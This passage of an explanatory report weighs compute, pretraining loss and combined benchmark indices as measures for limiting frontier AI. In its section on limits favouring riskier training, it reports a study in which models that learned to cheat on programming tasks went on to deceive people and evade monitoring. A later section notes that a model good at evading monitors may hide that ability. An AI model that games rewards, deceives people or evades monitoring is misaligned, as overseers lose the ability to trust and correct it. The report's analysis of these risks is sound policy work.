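Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues took the results from other people's papers, and many of the gains are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on several tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 20 on those tests.

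A gain on one task may not carry over to others. Training InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on that task but none on many standard language tests. Even so, the low costs matter for regulation, because only a few companies can afford to pretrain a frontier model but many people can afford to improve one afterwards. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, with precautions starting before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

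### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation comes in two main versions. In one, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token that came next in the text. In the other, the teacher writes worked solutions and the student learns to predict them like any other text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

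Distillation can also make reinforcement learning much cheaper. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra has benchmark scores comparable to those of o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning took about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, the model NVIDIA started from. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed far less. Its developers ran 90 steps, with 64 problems in each step and eight attempts at each problem. If the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the model wrote about 460 million tokens:

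6 × (1.4 × 10¹⁰) × (4.6 × 10⁸) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute. But both developers had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning generated by stronger ones. NVIDIA used DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini. The compute-heavy exploration had already happened when those stronger models were trained. Because other companies owned those models, NVIDIA and Microsoft could only have estimated the compute used to train them, even if a law had required them to report it.

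Benchmarks may overstate the capability of distilled models. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so a student model that matches its teacher's score may still be worse at unfamiliar tasks.

The EU's rules don't count the compute used to train helper models, which are easy to overlook for the same reason teacher models are. Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, may require a developer to generate and grade millions of responses. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's researchers partly credited such a system for their 2025 gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

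### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each new whole-numbered GPT model used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released just over five months earlier. This comparison includes post-training but not experiments. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

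Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that costs $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train can match one that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training problems and the compute for experiments, and that competition, especially from Anthropic's coding models, pushed it to release something sooner.

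Scores on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, fit this account. GPT-4.5 scores 137 and GPT-5 scores 150. Even o1, released before either of them, scores 142. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and the last version of GPT-4o scores almost the same.

*RL environments and RL for science*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, models with ECI scores of 130, 142, 147 and 150 all have the same pretraining compute. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this in any source the firm cites, and Epoch AI considers it quite possible that o3 was built on the later GPT-4.1.

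Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again. The reduction was possible because post-training had used so little compute. Once post-training made up a large part of the total, scaling it further would require more compute overall. In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

### Did progress speed up?

If reasoning models bring large gains for little compute, overall progress should have sped up when they arrived. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. o1-preview did not come out until September, so the April estimate could be off by a few months, or other improvements may have started the acceleration.

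Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the idea more carefully. It fits eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checks how well each predicts later ones. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), one line for reasoning models and another for the rest did better than a single straight line. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

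The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In it, models write machine-learning programs for unusual tasks, with five attempts and no outside tools. Developers may not have aimed their reinforcement learning at work under such tight limits. The data also include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so a modest speed-up could be hard to detect. But the other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so the acceleration may be smaller in work that programs can't grade.

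Training compute explains little of the acceleration. Epoch AI says that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Some developers trained much larger models, but these were not clearly better than the best smaller models.

### Adding up all the training

California's SB 53 and the EU's rules count post-training compute as well as pretraining compute, and Epoch AI's database adds the two together. This total would still miss most of o1's improvement over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, because it would be at most about 10% higher for o1, while the gain was equivalent to using nine times the pretraining compute.

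The sum counts all operations equally, but the gain from an extra operation depends on how many of the same kind came before. Scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time a developer multiplies one kind of compute by a given factor. Suppose a developer has used 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for post-training, the usual ratio until late 2024. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training then became at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Tripling post-training takes 2 more units and tripling pretraining takes 200, so each added operation of post-training contributes at least 100 times as much. This advantage disappears once the two stages use the same amount of compute.

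Ord's figures are less favourable to reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute must grow a millionfold to match the benefit of a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is six tenfold steps instead of two. An operation of reinforcement learning would then add about 33 times as much benefit as one of pretraining when reinforcement learning uses a hundredth as much compute, and a third as much when the two stages are equal. On both sets of figures, the relative benefit of an operation changes by a factor of 100 as reinforcement learning grows from the first level to the second. A law therefore could not correct the compute total by giving each operation of reinforcement learning a fixed weight.

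Epoch AI warns that the sum of pretraining and reasoning training compute could become a worse guide to capability as reasoning training grows, if the high returns to reasoning training continue. If those returns diminish as they have in pretraining, the sum could become a better guide, because operations in the two stages would then be closer in value.

Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord calculates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation. That information can still be very valuable, because it is about the model's own attempts at the kind of task people want done.

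Its value depends on the base model too. Shen and colleagues summarise their chess results in a formula:

Score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the compute used for reinforcement learning and C₀ a fixed reference amount of that compute. A lower loss raises the score at C₀, and more pretraining tokens raise g, the gain from each tenfold increase in C. The same pattern appeared in a language model with a billion parameters trained on mathematics. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* (2026) that lowering the pretraining loss of Cursor's next coding model improved the results of reinforcement learning. The same 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning can therefore produce quite different gains on two base models.

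The choice of problems also matters, according to *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), as does how a developer divides the compute. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommends that papers report separately how much went to generating attempts, updating the model and scoring answers. The total is also harder to measure from outside than in pretraining. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining, so an inspector who applied the pretraining rate to all chip-hours could overstate the compute used for reinforcement learning by a factor of about two.

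Inference compute doesn't belong in the sum, because it is a property of each use of the model. Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a 30,000-token answer takes 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a billionth of its pretraining compute. That is enough to give a user the benefit of longer reasoning on one hard question. Adding up all users' inference would measure the model's popularity. The total would change every day while the parameters stayed the same, and nobody would know it before release.

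A standard inference allowance for each answer would also go out of date. In April 2025, o4-mini generated 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to reach that score. Testers can report the inference budget alongside each score, but they cannot convert it into a fixed amount of training compute.

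## Is pretraining loss a better measure than compute?

Pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute total misses, but it leaves out reinforcement learning. It is therefore a good measure of how well a developer has pretrained a model but a poor measure of what the finished model can do. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures they had previously kept private, but they disagreed about whether to base limits on loss.

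### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for loss on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge body of data. A compression program can store the next token in one bit if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, and in three bits if the model gives it 1/8. The lower the model's average loss, the smaller the compressed file. If progress in AI is largely progress in compression, loss is the obvious measure to track.

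Unlike a FLOP count, loss also responds to better methods. If a new technique triples algorithmic efficiency, the FLOP count of a 10²⁵ FLOP run stays the same, but by the 2020 scaling law its loss falls by about 5%. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason in a comment that appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

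Pachocki's other main argument is that benchmarks go out of date. Models soon score close to the maximum on tests of particular tasks, whereas perplexity has remained the same measure for years, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Developers can also forecast loss from smaller runs, track it during pretraining and measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they could stop at a limit before they had a finished model to test.

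Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a specified milestone, and the next limit would then apply. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI research could come as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring can keep up.

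### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own private source code, which it had held out of their training. KIberblick gives these values, with the abilities that Pachocki associates with each:

| Model | Loss | New abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
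| A newer model | About 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

Based on the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw (2026) guesses in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform* that the newer model is probably GPT-6.2 Astra or an unreleased model with the same pretraining. Pachocki reports that soon after OpenAI switched to a model at this level, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread.

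Pachocki expects further abilities that change the field when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones, and suspects that nobody may be testing for them yet. Not knowing which abilities to expect is a serious weakness in a warning system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the chart. The table matches abilities to losses after the fact, and reinforcement learning improved a great deal over the same period, so loss can't fully explain the abilities in the later rows.

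Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI introduced reasoning models and went from o1 to GPT-5. A regulator who looked only at pretraining loss would have concluded that very little had changed.

Nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, either. Pachocki acknowledges that small improvements near that floor could correspond to large jumps in ability. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.20. Equal drops in loss may therefore represent very different amounts of progress, and a limit set at a round number could be much looser or tighter than it looks.

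### The break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, leaving out OpenAI's latest internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 would take about five or six months at the newer rate and around three years at the older one.

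The factor of seven is uncertain. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The slow line also averages over uneven progress. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released in March 2023, but by only about 0.01 more over the two years to o3. Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that its held-out sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the break.

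If the break is real, it could come from larger runs, better methods, or AI systems that are speeding up the research. The last would be the most worrying, because faster research produces better models, which could speed it up again. But gw thinks the default explanation should be that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then scaled up quickly with chips it already had. METR left this explanation out, which gw criticises. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time for the scale-up, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

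The drops in loss are roughly the size gw's account would predict. Loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years between GPT-3.5 and the model with a loss of 0.76, or 0.058 a year. It also fell by about 0.058 a year between GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024 with a loss of 0.904, and the same model. OpenAI's average rate of improvement could therefore have stayed much the same over the long run, with a stall followed by a catch-up.

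The 2020 scaling law gives another rough check:

(0.904 / 0.76)^(1/0.05) ≈ 32

The fall from GPT-4o's loss would need about 32 times as much effective compute. Efficiency gains of three- to sixfold a year compound to between 9- and 36-fold in two years, not counting any growth in the training runs. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their law to web text rather than code, so the 32 could be well off, but a backlog of research and larger runs together seem quite capable of producing the drop. AI could still have contributed to some of that research.

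Anthropic's figures, published on 4 December, help a little. In an update to its analysis, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. We would expect this if OpenAI was catching up after a stall and Anthropic wasn't, but that would still leave Anthropic's smaller acceleration unexplained.

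### Why the capability indices show no matching break

If lower loss makes models more capable, an abrupt change in loss should show up in capability scores. METR found no break around February 2026 in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI). Conversely, OpenAI's loss barely moved in the months after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, yet Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year from then on, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

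The METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation on 5 December. They think models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when the underlying model's loss hardly changes. The balance between lower loss and better use of output tokens has varied over time across OpenAI's models. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they combine the two kinds of progress.

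A made-up example shows how a break could disappear. Suppose a capability index rises by 14 points in 2025, with 12 points from better use of output tokens and 2 from lower loss. In 2026, 2 points come from better use of tokens and 12 from lower loss. The contribution from lower loss has grown sixfold, but the index still rises by 14 points.

METR published the idea as a research note, which goes through less review than its full reports, and the three researchers offer it only as a possibility. Testers could check it by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens. If the explanation is right, scores under that limit should show the 2026 break much more clearly. It is also possible that predicting OpenAI's code very well adds little to the abilities that the indices cover.

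Some evidence supports the view that the indices respond strongly to reinforcement learning. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist examines each company separately and finds that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not show a similar acceleration until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain both, if Anthropic adopted it later. The data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist says, but each company seems to have sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

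### Equal losses and unequal scores

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models, and welcomed OpenAI's openness. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objection is to using it as a limit. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists:

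| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose OpenAI had agreed not to let its models' loss fall below 0.88. GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit, while o3, which scores 12 points higher, would have been allowed. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's point that the limit would stop the weaker model first.

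A compute threshold could easily lead to the same mistake, and switching to loss doesn't fix it. Loss is, if anything, a worse measure here, because total training compute at least includes the operations used for reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

Loss works better for comparing the two models in the table that had no reasoning training. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. This is only one pair, but it fits how researchers use loss, which is to compare models before post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise attributes much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

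Anthropic's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the same company measured them on the same text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and about 140. Such similar losses suggest the three have the same base model, or nearly the same one, in which case almost all of the improvement came after pretraining.

Pachocki had already conceded that reasoning raises capability dramatically without lowering perplexity, and that you can't tell from a loss figure what a model can do. Kaplan and Pachocki therefore agree on most of the facts, but disagree about how much a limit should depend on a measure with these shortcomings.

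A lower loss doesn't even guarantee more correct predictions of text, because it also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. Model A picks the right one 90% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.99. Model B is right 85% of the time and gives its choice 0.85:

Loss of A = −0.90 ln 0.99 − 0.10 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.47

Loss of B = −0.85 ln 0.85 − 0.15 ln 0.15 ≈ 0.42

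Model B has the better loss although it makes more mistakes, because A puts so much probability on its wrong answers. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show that a more confident model needs a matching rise in accuracy to achieve a lower perplexity. They also prove that, for a broad class of transformers, if a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which its perplexity is very low but its predictions are wrong. The proof doesn't establish how common such sequences are in practice. They are probably a minor problem for a limit based on a large and varied sample of text, but they are another reason not to rely on a small sample.

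### Comparing one lab with another

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code and in their own units, so their figures can't be compared directly. A lower loss should mean a better model, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has a loss of 0.279, while an OpenAI model that is among the strongest of 2026 has a loss of 0.76. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

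Some of this comes from how the models split text into tokens. Llama 3's tokens are about 24% longer than Llama 2's in English, so if the two models predicted a passage equally well overall, Llama 3's loss per token would be about 24% higher. By comparison, OpenAI's entire fall in loss, from 0.99 to 0.76, is only 23%.

The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. If the new tokens were 3% longer on OpenAI's code, an equally good model would go from 0.91 to about 0.94. The flat stretch after GPT-4 could then hide more than a year of progress at the old rate.

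Developers can remove this distortion by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would still need to test the models on the same text, because repetitive code is easier to predict than varied prose, and a model trained on a lot of one programming language will do better on that language. A company's private code also tends to resemble other code by the same engineers, some of which may be in the training data.

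The shapes of the companies' loss curves are also hard to compare. A fall of 0.01 is about 1% of OpenAI's loss at GPT-4o's level but nearly 4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and a curve flattens near its floor even if research is moving as fast as ever. It's reasonable to ask whether and when each company's curve bends, but much harder to say which company is improving faster.

A shared test would need text that no developer had trained on, which is hard to ensure once developers have the text. OpenAI's use of private code makes contamination less likely but also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement. An independent body could hold the text and run it through each company's base models, but companies would have to give that body access to models they don't normally release.

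### How a developer could game a limit

Developers usually want their models to score well, so people worry about inflated results. Under a limit on loss, a developer that wants to continue instead has a reason to make its loss look higher than it is. Kaplan argues that this would be easy and would require almost no sacrifice. Changes to how a company organises training, or to the format of the evaluation, can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model.

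A company could relabel the last part of pretraining, in which the model sees the best code and mathematics, as the first part of post-training. The loss at the official end of pretraining would be higher, but customers would use an identical model. If the company knew that the limit applied to loss on code, it could also leave much of the code data until later in training. Rules could define when pretraining ends and require measurements at several points, but they would raise the same arguments over categories that make training compute hard to define.

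Compute is harder to game, as Heim and Koessler argued, and an inspector can check a reported total against chip records. To check a loss figure, an inspector needs the model and the test text, and has to know that the company didn't tune the model to do badly on that text.

Gaming matters less if the aim is only to track progress. A company that publishes its loss to inform the public, with no penalty attached, has little reason to make it look worse, and may want a good figure to impress investors. Pretraining loss could be useful to researchers now but become less reliable once a commitment depended on it.

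### Would a limit favour riskier training?

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains a model to get reward, and a badly designed task may reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and, according to 凤凰网科技, thinks flawed ones were one cause of some recent incidents.

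Other research suggests that such flaws can spread beyond the task where they start. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in situations that were not part of the training.

This evidence shows that reinforcement learning can go wrong, but it doesn't establish that a limit on loss would make AI more dangerous overall. It would help to compare two equally capable models, one of which got more of its capability from pretraining and the other from reinforcement learning. The danger also depends on how much extra reinforcement learning the limit would cause. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to do as much as is profitable, though a cap on pretraining would free chips and staff for more.

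A cap might also limit the gains from reinforcement learning, which worked better on well-pretrained models in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments. If that holds at the frontier, a developer stuck at a given loss would eventually gain less from reinforcement learning. It could still improve its models a lot before then, since GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but are 22 AECI points apart.

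Pachocki's limits would use other measurements as well as perplexity, so a large jump in capability from reinforcement learning could in principle trigger a limit on one of those instead. Kaplan's objection is strongest against a limit on loss alone. How well it applies to Pachocki's proposal depends on what the other measurements are and whether each could be enough on its own to stop a model.

Lorica points to another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train, then apply them all at once when the limit moved. If gw is right about OpenAI, something similar has already happened by accident, when two years of research produced a sudden fall in loss. A common limit could therefore lead to long pauses followed by big jumps, unless the next limit was close enough to keep the jumps small.

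### Several measures and outside evaluators

Kaplan would still track pretraining loss but add three measures: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A model like o3 would stand out on capability after training even though its pretraining loss is ordinary. The ability to evade monitoring indicates danger more directly than any general score, because a very capable model that overseers can monitor reliably may be safer than a weaker one that they can't. Measuring the speedup in research addresses the possibility that worries both companies most, that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can supervise the process.

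Those measures lack some of the advantages of loss. Loss is a single calculation on a fixed text, so two engineers with the same model and text should get the same answer. A capability score is available only after training, and it depends on how hard testers try. A model that is good at evading monitors may also hide that ability well. Estimating how much AI speeds up research requires guessing how fast the work would have gone without it.

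Anthropic had already begun publishing related figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The last measure still involves compute, but it describes the whole company rather than one training run.

Anthropic also plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as these. This would partly solve the verification problem, because evaluators inside a company could see whether it had moved training from one stage to another to stay above a loss limit. If other developers let them in too, the same evaluators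 could test every company's base models on one secret text, and the heights of the loss curves could then be compared between companies.

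## Can many benchmarks be combined into one capability scale?

A capability index uses the test scores of finished models, so it reflects the effects of reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss misses. Researchers can combine dozens of benchmarks into one scale well enough to rank models and track progress over many years. The scale is less reliable for measuring how much better one model is than another, because the size of the gap between their scores depends partly on how the designers set up the scale.

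A single benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of capability. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better, and o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. An index combines easy and hard tests so that every model faces some that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

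Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing, where pupils often sit different papers. It estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time, on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapts the idea to AI models:

Expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. The slope is steep when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, and the benchmark then saturates quickly.

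Take a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3. The paper puts GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65:

GPT-4o: σ(3 × (1.77 − 2.0)) = σ(−0.69) ≈ 33%

GPT-5: σ(3 × (2.65 − 2.0)) = σ(1.95) ≈ 88%

If a later model were as far above GPT-5 on the capability scale as GPT-5 is above GPT-4o, it would score 99% on this benchmark. The two steps are equal on the scale, but the first raises the benchmark score by more than 50 percentage points and the second by only 11.

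Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all until the formula's results are as close as possible to the known scores. It also applies a small penalty to extreme values, because otherwise a model with perfect scores would be given infinite capability. The paper's data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

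### Comparing models that share no test

The missing scores matter less than one might expect, because other models provide a link. Suppose model A has taken only benchmark X, model B has taken only benchmark Y, and each scored 50%. Model M has taken both, scoring 88% on X and 12% on Y. If both slopes are 1, M's scores give:

C(M) − D(X) = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

C(M) − D(Y) = ln(0.12 / 0.88) ≈ −2

Y is therefore 4 units harder than X. A's capability equals the difficulty of X, and B's equals the difficulty of Y, so B is 4 units more capable than A. The formula also predicts that A would score about 2% on Y, which someone could check.

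The comparison depends on the accuracy of M's scores. If M's developer had trained it on questions like those in X, X would look easier than it is and A would look weaker. One distorted score has less effect when many models link the benchmarks. The program also needs several models per benchmark to estimate the slopes, which the example assumed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore leaves out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

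Educational testers work from the answers to individual questions, but the paper uses each model's average score on a benchmark because developers often publish nothing more detailed. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in the index without adding any information. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the program has little data on their difficulty and probably overestimates it.

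### The zero point and the unit

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores would stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would also leave the predictions unchanged. Since all these versions fit the data equally well, the scale's designers have to choose one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

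The ECI uses the same method with continuously updated data, but it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calls this choice arbitrary and may revisit it. With these values, one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points. This conversion works for GPT-4.5, which is 0.28 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the paper. That converts to an ECI of 137, the same score Epoch AI gives it.

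An ECI score means little without the test results it corresponds to. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 scored 78% on a set of mock math competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath. A version of GPT-5 nano with an ECI three points lower scored 8% on FrontierMath.

The index combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's documentation. The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers. Developers may report only their most flattering results, and Epoch AI relies on the other two sources to limit the resulting bias. It looks for benchmarks that are varied, widely used, economically valuable and not yet saturated, and a model needs scores on at least four of them. Each new result changes the whole fit, so an old model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2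 Astra were at the top of the index in late 2026, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* computes its error bars by moving one model's capability away from its best value until the formula's overall error has grown by 5%. The bars show how tightly the data constrain a score, but they don't give a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value, and they don't account for uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. At the end of 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or 5 ECI points, which is about four months of progress at the usual rate, so their exact order deserves little trust.

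### Anthropic's version

Anthropic began including its own index, AECI, in its models' technical documents in 2026, starting with Claude Mythos Preview. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, explains that AECI follows Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online digest, reports that AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable, even though both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

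Private tests can stay harder than public ones, and other developers are less likely to have trained on them. But outsiders can't rerun them or see what they cover. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and its first published AECI mistakenly used the later one as the anchor, set at 130. It corrected this with Opus 4.7. The two models are about three points apart on AECI, so a reader comparing the two documents could have mistaken the correction for a small gain.

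Anthropic uses the index to look for acceleration by fitting two connected lines to the scores over time and comparing their slopes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's examination of the company's progress, which found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace the argument.

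A bend in an index is fairly weak evidence by itself. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried a similar test on simulated data. The test detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations where the rate had not changed. The choice of benchmarks can matter too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of the public ECI, and treats Anthropic's separate index as a complication.

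### Measuring difficulty in human time

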